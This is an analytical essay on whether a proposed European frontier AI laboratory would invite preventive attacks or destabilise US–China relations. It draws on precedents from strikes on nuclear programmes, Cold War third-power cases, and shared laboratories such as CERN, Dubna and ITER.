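
### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallel is how states responded to countries that seemed to be building nuclear weapons. In 2010 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. Many of the actual attacks took place during wars already under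 way, including the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s.

By these standards EFAI is an unlikely target for China, because its members are democracies and China has not recently fought any of them. Russia has more history of conflict with them. The study provides little evidence about attacks on nuclear-armed countries such as France, because it did not cover them. American and Soviet leaders considered striking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and decided against it.

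The case most like a shared laboratory is Osirak, a research reactor that French companies built near Baghdad. Iraq owned it, had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and accepted international inspection, but this did not satisfy Israel. In April 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli agents, blew up reactor parts in a warehouse on the French coast. Iranian aircraft damaged the site in September 1980, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel struck before the reactor held nuclear fuel because a later attack could have spread radioactive material. A similar deadline could hurry an attack on an AI laboratory if leaders thought its model would soon be able to defend itself.

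Scholars disagree about whether Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor worked. Its defenders say that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians would have noticed large changes. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid removed the part of the programme that outsiders could see and turned a hesitant effort into a secret, much more determined one. By one common count, the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War ended the programme.

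Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

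On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time with aims well beyond the nuclear programme, and killed its supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American forces. The first round of attacks had not settled the problem, and the fighting now became a regional war. Hendrycks and Khoja published their comparison with Iran between the two rounds, when limited attacks still looked more manageable.

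### Data centres in recent wars

Armies have already hit data centres. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre in an early cruise missile attack. The damage mattered less because Ukraine had changed its law just before the invasion and moved much of its data to computers abroad.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The centres were hit even though Amazon's customers were mostly civilian, and banks and other businesses in the region lost services. According to Fars, an Iranian news agency, the aim in Bahrain was to discover how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work.

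Both attacks happened in wars that had begun for other reasons. No government is publicly known to have bombed a data centre because it feared the AI a rival was training there. The strikes still weaken Wildeford and Delaney's argument that governments consider missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. If a war over Taiwan drew in NATO, China could attack European computing centres for helping NATO's war effort, even if they had been founded for peaceful purposes.

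### What would calm outsiders?

EFAI's founders could try to reassure other governments with a civilian charter, open publication, foreign staff and inspection. This is difficult because, as Jervis observed, preparations for attack and defence can look alike.

A civilian charter would limit the laboratory's own work, but its members could still put the results to military use. France has had a military AI agency since 2024, with a budget of about €300 million a year, compared with roughly €200 million for EFAI. In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a civilian company. The EU has also set up €150 billion in defence loans, which governments can spend on AI among other things. A Chinese analyst would expect any useful method from EFAI to reach European armies within months, whatever the charter said. The charter would be more convincing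 if it also barred members' defence ministries from using the laboratory's computers and from hiring its staff until several years after they left.

Publishing the laboratory's results would give outsiders access to them too, but outsiders could not tell whether the laboratory had published everything, and one unpublished model could matter more than many published papers.

Openness can also confirm a rival's fears. Powell pointed out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, confessed that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Visitors to EFAI would be reassured if they found ordinary research, but finding AI systems that were designing much better AI systems without human help would give them good evidence to justify an attack.

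Foreign staff can report on a laboratory, and their presence can make a rival more reluctant to attack it. Israel bombed Osirak on a Sunday, reportedly because it expected the foreign workers to be away. In June 2025, when more than 200 Russians were working at Bushehr, President Putin said that Israel had agreed to ensure their safety. Israel did not bomb the reactor, though it also had reason to avoid a radioactive leak. This protection lasts only while the staff stay, and Russia evacuated many of its workers during the war of 2026. A few Chinese scientists at EFAI would offer some reassurance in ordinary times, but European security services might send them home in a crisis, and Beijing would then wonder what the laboratory was hiding.

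Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though it was under international inspection. One inspector, Roger Richter, resigned after the raid and told the US Senate that the inspections could not have ruled out a secret weapons effort. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared that Iran had broken its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel had been preparing for months, so the declaration probably did not cause the attack, but it made the attack easier to justify.

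Inspectors could check how many chips an AI laboratory has, who uses them and whether anyone is training a large model on them, but not what governments will later do with that model. So they could show more easily that a project is small than that it is civilian. That would suit EFAI well, because its small size is the most reassuring thing about it.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, while making their own harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making American AI more resilient instead of trying to win the race. Europe could ask to be included in this commitment, and its laboratory could keep backups in several countries so that an attacker would gain less. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals may see heavy protection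 as preparation for racing, but this is a much greater worry for a gigawatt data centre than for a laboratory that shares public supercomputers.

### Do several owners make an attack costlier?

If a rival attacked a laboratory owned by seven countries, each of their governments could respond with sanctions, expulsions of diplomats or force. That threat would strongly deter an open military attack on EFAI, but mainly because all seven countries belong to NATO and France has nuclear weapons, so a purely French laboratory would have nearly the same protection.

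Foreign partners without an alliance have offered much less protection. France built the Osirak reactor, and when Israel bombed it, France protested but did not retaliate. The reactor was never rebuilt. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria to build, and North Korea did nothing. Neither reactor was jointly owned, so these cases show only that building a site, or working there, does not commit a country to defending it.

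The Nord Stream gas pipelines are a better test of shared ownership. Russia's Gazprom owned Nord Stream 1 together with German, Dutch and French companies. In September 2022, explosions wrecked both pipes of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two pipes of Nord Stream 2. German prosecutors came to suspect a group of Ukrainians. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to extradite one suspect to Germany, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, welcomed the decision. Germany and Poland are both founders of EFAI. If someone secretly sabotaged the laboratory, its owners might also disagree about who did it and whether to respond.

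Having more owners can also give saboteurs more ways into the laboratory. If each of seven members had an independent 5% chance each year of letting in a saboteur, the chance of at least one getting in that year would be about 30%, compared with 5% for a single national laboratory with the same standards.

Spreading out EFAI's computers would probably protect it better than sharing its ownership. If five supercomputers in different countries each supplied a fifth of its computing time, destroying one would leave 80% intact. But universities, weather forecasters and companies also rely on Europe's public supercomputers. An attack on the laboratory would disrupt their work too, so the host country would probably treat it as an attack on its own infrastructure.

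## What third powers have done to superpower crises in the past

A third AI laboratory could change how Washington and Beijing treat each other even if nobody attacks it. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether a rivalry between two great powers becomes more or less dangerous when other powers join in. The closest examples come from the nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union had to react to a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, a French bomb and a Chinese one. Applying these arguments and cases to AI laboratories is again an inference.

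### Are two great powers safer than three?

In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Waltz explained why he preferred two great powers to several. He argued that the superpowers watched each other so closely that neither was likely to misjudge what the other would fight for. Each could also restrain its allies, as the United States did when it forced Britain and France to withdraw after they invaded Egypt in 1956.

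*Back to the Future* (Mearsheimer 1990) made a similar case as the Cold War ended. With more great powers, there are more pairs that might fight, and leaders have to guess who will join which side. States that ought to unite against an aggressor may each wait for another to act. A system of three powers has a special danger, because two can combine and leave the third with no possible ally. Mearsheimer also thought that the ratio of power between the two strongest states affected the risk of war more than the ratio between any other two. A laboratory of EFAI's size would hardly change that ratio.

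Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. A government with several rivals has less attention to spare for each, which slows arms races. Its opponent on one question may be its partner on another, so hostility is less likely to become total. Countries between two camps can also suggest compromises or host talks, as France did for American and North Vietnamese negotiators in 1968.

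Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides disagree. A system of *n* powers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship, three have three and four have six. If every pair is equally dangerous, the total danger rises quickly as powers are added. But suppose each power divides its attention equally among its rivals, and a pair is dangerous only to the extent that its members pay attention to each other. The table sets the danger with two powers at 1.

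| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Danger if all pairs are equally risky | Danger if one side's attention is enough | Danger if both sides must pay attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |

The last column multiplies the two sides' attention because an arms race needs both to keep reacting. Deutsch and Singer are right under that assumption, but Waltz is right if one frightened government can start an arms race alone.

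EFAI would have a small effect either way. Suppose Washington and Beijing each gave 5% of their attention to Europe and the other 95% to each other, while Europe divided its attention equally between them. If danger between two powers requires each to focus on the other, the total danger would fall from 1 to about 0.95.

### What happened when scholars counted wars

In 1972 J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first well-known statistical test of whether the distribution of power among the major powers was related to war. For five-year periods between 1820 and 1965, they measured how population, cities, steel, energy, soldiers and military spending were distributed among these states, and compared this with the months each then spent at war. A more even spread of power went with less war in the nineteenth century but more war in the twentieth.

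In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Frank Wayman tried to explain such contradictions by separating two things that earlier writers had treated as one. The first is the share of the major powers' strength held by the top two states. The second is how far alliances divide the powers into opposing camps. He measured the second by counting each bloc of mutual allies as one pole and dividing the number of poles by the number of major powers, so five powers in two blocs would score 0.4. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

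Wayman classed a period as bipolar in power if the top two states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities. By that standard, power was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the major powers' interstate wars began in those years. Wars therefore began slightly less often in multipolar years, but they were much larger. Three-quarters of them were of high magnitude, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars under bipolarity were of low magnitude.

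Alliances had a different effect. In the twentieth century, a shift away from rigid blocs coincided with less war, which supports Deutsch and Singer. In the nineteenth century, however, blocs loosened before wars. Wayman suspected that rising hostility had both made governments avoid firm commitments to allies and caused the wars, but he could not test this.

Power in frontier AI is bipolar by Wayman's standard, and would remain so even if the EU doubled its computing capacity. EFAI would not loosen the alliances either, since its founders all remain in NATO. A laboratory that had neutral members or worked with both rivals would fit Deutsch and Singer's argument better.

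Later studies have not settled the matter. Wayman reported that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita grouped all states into blocs, counted the possible interactions among them, and found more war in the twentieth century when there were more interactions. But a bloc of Finland and Mongolia added as many interactions to that count as NATO did. Bueno de Mesquita's *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978) also suggested that leaders become uncertain when the system changes, regardless of how many powers it has. If so, a new laboratory would be most unsettling in its first years.

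Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and rarer when it was spread very evenly or very unevenly. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* describes Ted Hopf's study of Europe between 1495 and 1559, which found that the frequency of war stayed roughly constant even though the number of leading powers changed. Haas (1970) concluded that bipolarity brought fewer but longer wars, while Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, found that wars between 1816 and 1992 lasted longer on average when there were more powers.

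*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) reports the most worrying result for a third laboratory. Motin studied three ancient systems with exactly three great powers, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China. Over 174 years, these systems had nine "central wars", in which most of the great powers fought and at least one's survival could be at stake. That is one every 19 years, compared with one every 35 years in systems of two powers and every 39 in systems of more than three. The second-strongest state started seven of the nine wars.

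Nine wars in 174 years is a small sample. If the true rate were one every 35 years, we would expect about five in that time, and nine or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The ancient kingdoms also had no nuclear weapons and could conquer each other outright. Motin does not count the EU as a great power today because it has no army of its own and no single command. He counts Russia as the third power, and it would be one with or without EFAI.

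Definitions can change the results a great deal. Mearsheimer counted nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, or one every 16 years, in a recent restatement reported by the Indian foreign policy magazine India's World. Motin's figure of one every 39 years comes from a stricter list of ten wars between 1556 and 1945. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009) attributes many of the conflicting findings to scholars' different definitions of polarity.

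Ties between countries may also matter more than the number of powers. *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System* (Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha, 2014) measured how far trade, democracy and membership of international organisations divide the world into separate groups. This division predicted conflict between states better than older measures such as polarity did.

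Mearsheimer admitted that no study had given conclusive evidence and that his case against multipolarity rested mainly on logic. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a review by the Stimson Center think tank, calls the evidence against multipolarity mostly circumstantial. The Cold War is nearly everyone's main example of peace between two powers, but both had nuclear weapons, and nobody can separate the effect of those weapons from the effect of there being only two powers. This evidence is too weak to support a prediction that a third AI laboratory would cause or prevent a war.

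### NATO's shared nuclear fleet

When more countries began to want nuclear weapons, theorists disagreed about whether the spread of these weapons would reduce stability. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) contrasted traditional theory, which held that a system of several powers was more stable than a system of two, with arms-control theory, which treated each new independent nuclear power as a threat to stability.

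In December 1960 the outgoing Eisenhower administration suggested that NATO countries jointly own nuclear missiles. The plan that followed was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 surface ships that would carry 200 Polaris missiles, with sailors from at least three countries on each ship. Washington would keep a veto over firing the missiles. The main aim was to give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons so that it would not build its own. An American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, sailed with a multinational crew in 1964 and 1965 to test the idea, but NATO never built the fleet.

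Although the plan was meant to prevent a German bomb, Soviet officials saw it as a step towards one, because a later American government might give up its veto. Some American officials encouraged this fear by suggesting that a united Europe might one day control the force.

There is little evidence that the plan changed Soviet arms spending. The fleet's 200 missiles would have joined 656 on American submarines, and the Soviet Union was already expanding its arsenal quickly after the Cuban missile crisis. The plan did not cause a military crisis either. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany was a main reason the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began pressuring West Berlin in 1958. If he is right, the prospect of a third power's bomb had already helped cause one of the worst crises of the Cold War. Other historians put more weight on the millions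 of East Germans leaving for the West, many of them through Berlin.

The plan for a shared NATO fleet did more visible damage to diplomacy. In August 1965 the United States proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons that left room for a shared NATO force. The Soviet draft a month later ruled one out. By the end of 1966 Washington had given up the fleet, and the two sides had largely agreed on wording that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to anyone. The fleet had also lost support inside NATO, where France rejected it and Britain proposed a different force. Poor relations over the Vietnam War and arguments about inspections, which lasted until early 1968, also hindered the talks. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

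Soviet leaders judged the fleet by the member they trusted least, and neither shared ownership nor the American veto over firing the missiles reassured them much. Chinese planners could likewise judge EFAI by the founder most likely to use its work for military purposes. EFAI would also lack the safeguard of a veto, since its members could use its research without anyone's permission.

### France as a second centre of decision

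France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and had nuclear bombers on alert by 1964. President Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. French strategists such as General André Beaufre argued that the French force also helped protect the whole alliance, because Soviet leaders who had to worry about a decision in Paris as well as one in Washington could never be sure that an attack on Western Europe would go unanswered.

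Suppose Soviet leaders thought there was a 50% chance that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe, and an independent 30% chance that France would. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%, so France's ability to decide for itself strengthens deterrence. But if the United States became less willing to help because Europe could defend itself, and the American chance fell to 25%, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.7, or about 48%, which is lower than the original 50% from the United States alone. A second government with nuclear weapons also adds another possible source of accidents.

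In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, costly and unconvincing as a deterrent. He wanted a single chain of command so that a nuclear war might stay limited. NATO partly changed its position in the Ottawa Declaration of June 1974, acknowledging that the British and French forces could play a deterrent role of their own and that they strengthened the alliance's overall deterrence. It did not adopt the French claim that separate decisions made the alliance safer.

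The French nuclear force had no clear effect on any superpower crisis. Its bombers were not yet ready during the Cuban crisis of 1962, and they played no visible part in October 1973, when American forces went on nuclear alert during a war in the Middle East. Western Europe was never invaded, but the French force may have added little to deterrence, because hundreds of thousands of American troops and thousands of American nuclear weapons were also there.

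British and French nuclear forces complicated arms control between the superpowers. During the talks that led to the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, Moscow claimed the right to more submarines if America's allies increased theirs. Ten years later, in talks on medium-range missiles, Moscow counted 162 British and French missiles on the American side, and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to reduce Soviet missiles in Europe to the same number. Washington refused because it did not control the French missiles and the British ones were Britain's last resort. The new American missiles were a larger problem, and the talks collapsed when the first of them arrived in Europe in November 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count the allies' forces in 1986, and the superpowers signed a treaty the following year, although France and Britain still had their missiles.

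De Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command in 1966, but Soviet negotiators still counted French missiles with America's. EFAI's founders have made no similar break. If China and the United States ever negotiated limits on AI, China would probably want to count European computing power with America's, and the United States would probably reply that it could not bargain away computing power it did not own.

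### How the superpowers reacted to China's bomb

No other new nuclear power alarmed both superpowers as much as China. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would upset the balance in Asia and make Mao Zedong's government more aggressive. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Soviet Union had helped China start the programme, and although the two had since fallen out badly, joining an American attack on another communist state would have been a major step.

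American officials disagreed about how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied ways to stop China's nuclear programme, including by military action. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would mainly deter attacks on China and would not change the balance of power enough to justify a strike. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, though they were still willing to sound out Moscow. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China carried out its first test on 16 October.

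Five years later the roles were reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969 and clashed again in August. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. President Nixon had already told his advisers that letting the Soviet Union crush China would be against American interests. Soviet leaders may have meant the question partly as a threat to push China into talks. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave the capital in October, but border talks began that month and no attack came.

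The border dispute, the ideological quarrel and Mao's wish to show strength explain the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 better than China's nuclear programme does. The programme did make the crisis more dangerous, because it gave Soviet planners a target and a reason to strike before China had more weapons. But it also made them more cautious, since a strike might have missed a few bombs that China could then have used to retaliate.

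China's arrival as a nuclear power raised military spending too. In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a missile defence system costing about $5 billion, and justified it by the Chinese threat. That threat was partly an excuse, because he also faced pressure at home to match a Soviet system before the 1968 election. The Soviet Union more than doubled its divisions near the Chinese border between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, though it would probably have done so because of the border fighting even if China had had no bomb. India, which had lost a war to China in 1962, tested its own nuclear device in 1974.

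China's nuclear programme sometimes helped the superpowers cooperate. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on above-ground nuclear tests, partly because Washington hoped it would hinder China's efforts to build a bomb. China and France refused to join. After China tested its first bomb, a committee of advisers led by Roswell Gilpatric urged President Johnson to make stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority. The test showed the superpowers that the danger was real, though they already had other reasons to limit the spread, above all Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

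In 1970 Soviet negotiators proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union act jointly if a third nuclear power planned a "provocative" attack. Nixon's government saw this as an attempt to use the United States against China and turned it down. A year later Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing. The Soviet Union soon agreed to a summit with Nixon, and many historians think it wanted to keep Washington and Beijing from growing too close. Nixon sought better relations with China more because of its size, position and quarrel with Moscow than because of its few nuclear weapons, so EFAI could not expect to gain similar influence from a successful model.

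### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A small nuclear arsenal can protect a country from a much stronger one. De Gaulle did not need to match the Soviet Union, because losing a few cities would have harmed it more than conquering France could have benefited it. Waltz therefore came to think that nuclear weapons would give a world of several great powers much of the simplicity he had admired in a world of two. A small AI laboratory offers no such protection. Europe could build a useful model, but could not use it to threaten Washington or Beijing with unbearable damage. The French argument for a second centre of decision therefore gives very little support to EFAI as a deterrent.

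The same weakness makes a preventive attack less tempting. Kennedy worried about China because even a primitive bomb would put American allies at risk at once, whereas EFAI is too small to cause similar fear. If it grew, outsiders might not get a signal as clear as China's 1964 nuclear test at Lop Nur, so governments might miss a real change or panic when nothing had changed.

AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile forces. Moscow could count 162 British and French missiles and demand something in return. A similar dispute about AI could last longer, because knowing how many chips Europe has would not settle what its models could do in a war.

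The largest difference between China's bomb and EFAI is that both rivals could copy a discovery made at EFAI to improve their own AI, whereas China's bomb did not improve American or Soviet bombs.

Copying would also make it harder for Washington and Beijing to keep others from getting the technology, as the superpowers tried to do with nuclear weapons after 1964. Inspectors can track the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, but once an AI model is public, running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. The two governments could still try to limit new frontier projects by restricting the supply of chips, and a shared interest in doing so might bring them closer. EFAI would then be one of the projects they wanted to restrict, and its founders would have much the same reason to refuse as de Gaulle had when he rejected the test ban in 1963.

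## What shared laboratories have done to relations between states

Governments have run shared laboratories since the 1950s, so there is a record to check, although none began as an AI laboratory. Countries that already get on well are the most likely to found a laboratory together, so the laboratory may deserve little credit for better relations if they were improving before it opened. It also matters which countries' relations improved. EFAI's seven members make up 21 pairs of countries, and the United States and China are not one of those pairs.

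### CERN and West Germany

Isidor Rabi, the American physicist who proposed the laboratory that became CERN, later called it a common effort by countries that had been "locked in mortal combat". He made the proposal at a UNESCO meeting in Florence in June 1950. A month earlier the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had announced a plan to put French and German coal and steel under common control. The French and American governments had already decided to bring West Germany back into Europe, and CERN was one of several ways to do it.

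*I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige 2004) describes CERN as partly an instrument of American policy. Rabi spoke with the State Department's permission. A shared laboratory would help West German physicists recover while keeping them in an institution that did no military work. American technology would benefit from European discoveries at a time when many American physicists were returning to weapons research. Because the work was unclassified, American visitors could also quietly find out how good their foreign colleagues were.

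Many Europeans thought Rabi was offering them a nuclear reactor as well as a particle accelerator, but he insisted that the offer did not include a reactor. A reactor had obvious industrial and military value, so each government would want to keep the benefits for itself and protect its own nuclear dealings with Washington, and the collaboration would collapse. Krige added in *CERN's early history revisited* that a reactor would also have excluded West Germany.

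CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bans military work. It also protects member governments from each other by letting them withhold any information that affects their security and by forbidding staff to take instructions from any government.

Frontier AI is more like a nuclear reactor than a particle accelerator. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) concluded from CERN's unusual origins that a "CERN for AI" was unlikely to work. He was considering a body that would only study AI's risks, and his doubts apply even more to one that builds powerful systems.

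No two countries have fought each other while both were members of CERN. But most of them also belonged to NATO or the European Community, which gave them much stronger reasons not to fight, so CERN probably contributed little to the peace between them.

### How Moscow and Washington reacted to CERN

Neither superpower was a member of CERN, which makes it the closest Cold War equivalent of a bloc facility, but Soviet officials considered it American. In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry that ran the Soviet atomic programme, told the Communist Party's Central Committee that Washington had orchestrated CERN and would make extensive use of its results. He also doubted that paying for a share of the equipment would guarantee communist countries access to it in a crisis, even in neutral Switzerland.

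CERN had made these suspicions worse, as Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto recount in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*. In 1955, CERN turned down an informal Soviet approach, apparently because it had stopped admitting new members for at least two years. Around the same time, French and Yugoslav physicists invited Poland to consider joining CERN, which looked like an attempt to split the Eastern bloc.

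In March 1956 eleven communist countries founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union opened up a secret nuclear laboratory to house it, according to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2024), in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. So the main Soviet reaction to CERN, a Western laboratory, was to found a rival that was less secret than the laboratory previously on the site. Vannikov's ministry also wanted the new institute to exchange scientists with CERN.

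A race to build higher-energy accelerators followed. Dubna's new machine could accelerate protons to 10 gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle energy. CERN reached 28 in 1960, a Soviet laboratory near Serpukhov reached 76 in 1967, and an American one near Chicago, later called Fermilab, reached 200 in 1972. A stronger accelerator did not threaten any other country. But if Beijing responded to EFAI by building a bigger AI laboratory, it would also be building something its army could use.

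The US government also disliked being left out. From 1967 Soviet and European physicists met every year without the Americans. In 1970 Philip Handler of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a Soviet-American group to plan the next generation of accelerators that would exclude Europeans, partly to counter CERN's plans for a larger machine. The president of the Soviet Academy refused to work on those terms. Hof and her colleagues call the American attitude "jealousy" and find that it led American officials to seek more cooperation with the Soviet Union.

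This is the most encouraging precedent for EFAI. If the laboratory had good links with Chinese scientists, some Americans might want links of their own to avoid falling behind. But American officials in 1970 believed they could work with Soviet physicists without helping the Soviet army much, and few officials in Washington believe that about Chinese AI researchers today.

### Physicists followed the diplomats

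CERN often describes its long relationship with Dubna as a bridge. Its *JINR (Observer status suspended)* notes that until 1990 the Dubna link was the only way for many East European scientists to take part in CERN's research. The link mattered a great deal to those scientists, but the dates suggest that it usually did not change relations between their governments.

CERN and Dubna first exchanged staff in 1960, seven years after Stalin's death and five years after President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev had begun to promote peaceful uses of the atom. Three physicists from Dubna spent six months at CERN, and two from CERN later spent six months at Dubna. The first large agreement came in 1966, when President de Gaulle was distancing France from NATO and wanted better relations with Moscow. More than a hundred French researchers and family members moved into a "French village" beside the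 Serpukhov accelerator.

Exchanges between the superpowers themselves came later still. The downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the Cuban missile crisis, and each side's insistence on getting exactly as much as it gave all slowed them. American particle physicists made their first long visit in 1970, when six of them stayed for six months. In 1974 CERN's managers, who plainly thought that politics would decide how much science was possible, put off renewing their Soviet agreements until they knew how the Helsinki talks on European security would turn out.

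The evidence is mixed. After Soviet tanks entered Prague in August 1968, many people questioned whether the exchanges should continue, but CERN and Serpukhov finished their first joint experiments by the end of that year. The crisis did not stop a project already under way, and the project kept a few people on each side talking to each other.

Physicists also wanted a true joint facility. In 1974 Robert Wilson, Fermilab's director, proposed merging his laboratory with CERN and Serpukhov into a World Physics Institute under one "super-council". Governments never agreed to build a world accelerator. A CERN observer had foreseen the obstacle in 1960, writing that "the main breakthrough required is political." A joint AI laboratory looks much harder to achieve than a particle physics facility, which Washington and Moscow could not agree on even during détente.

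### CERN after the invasion of Ukraine

About 1,000 scientists from Russian-based institutes worked at CERN before February 2022. Decades-long contact with Russian science did not stop President Putin from invading Ukraine, an associate member of CERN. It also did not stop Russian research institutes from publicly supporting the war, although some Russian scientists at CERN signed statements against it.

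CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 its council decided to end cooperation with Russia when their agreement expired on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 of the affected scientists found jobs with European or American institutions and could stay. CERN also had to replace 50 million Swiss francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised. A spokeswoman for the Russian foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). The break had no visible effect on the war.

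CERN's council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which is legally an international organisation, although Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) describes how CERN cancelled joint conferences in 2022 and barred its own scientists from the institute's committees. But CERN kept its agreement with the institute, and in 2024 it allowed the agreement to continue for another five years. According to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts*, 321 Dubna scientists can still be associated with CERN.

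Critics think this was a mistake. The Ukrainian-born physicist Tetiana Berger-Hrynova argues that scientists at the Dubna institute helped turn the town into a centre of the Russian arms industry, which makes cruise missiles there, and that the institute gives Russia a way around sanctions. The institute's charter limits its research to peaceful purposes, but Ukraine sanctioned the institute in August 2025.

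Others want to keep at least one channel open. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who grew up in Dubna, warned that young Russians who can no longer go to CERN may turn to China or use their skills for the military. Both sides have a point, and a joint AI laboratory would face the same argument in any crisis over Taiwan. Dubna's history suggests that the laboratory's legal form would matter. An independent international organisation could survive a quarrel that ended every agreement between national institutes, but because it could, each government would suspect the other of using it as cover.

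### Members that fought each other anyway

Member states of the shared laboratory at Dubna have repeatedly fought each other, which suggests that sharing a laboratory does not prevent war. For example, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, a founding member, less than eight months after the founders signed the agreement.

| Facility | Fighting or invasion between members |
| --- | --- |
| CERN | None |
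| Dubna | Soviet invasions of Hungary (1956) and Czechoslovakia (1968); Russia and Georgia (2008); Russia and Ukraine (from 2014); Armenia and Azerbaijan (2020) |
| International Space Station | None |
| ITER | China and India (2020) |
| SESAME | Iran and Pakistan (2024); Israel and Iran (from 2024) |

Membership in shared laboratories has followed the relations that countries already had. CERN's members were mostly allies, while Dubna's included the Soviet Union and countries it dominated against their will. Members often left when those relations broke down. China and Albania left Dubna, as JINR notes, around the time they fell out with Moscow in the 1960s. The Czech Republic left at the end of 2022 after 66 years, and Ukraine and Poland also moved to leave, according to Výzkumné infrastruktury's *Czech Republic withdraws from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (2022).

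ITER, the fusion experiment in southern France, is the closest existing thing to a joint facility, since the United States, China and Russia are all members. The idea gained political support when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed cooperation on fusion at their first summit in 1985. That cooperation symbolized a thaw that both leaders wanted for other reasons. The agreement to build the reactor took another 21 years, and the United States withdrew from the project for several of them.

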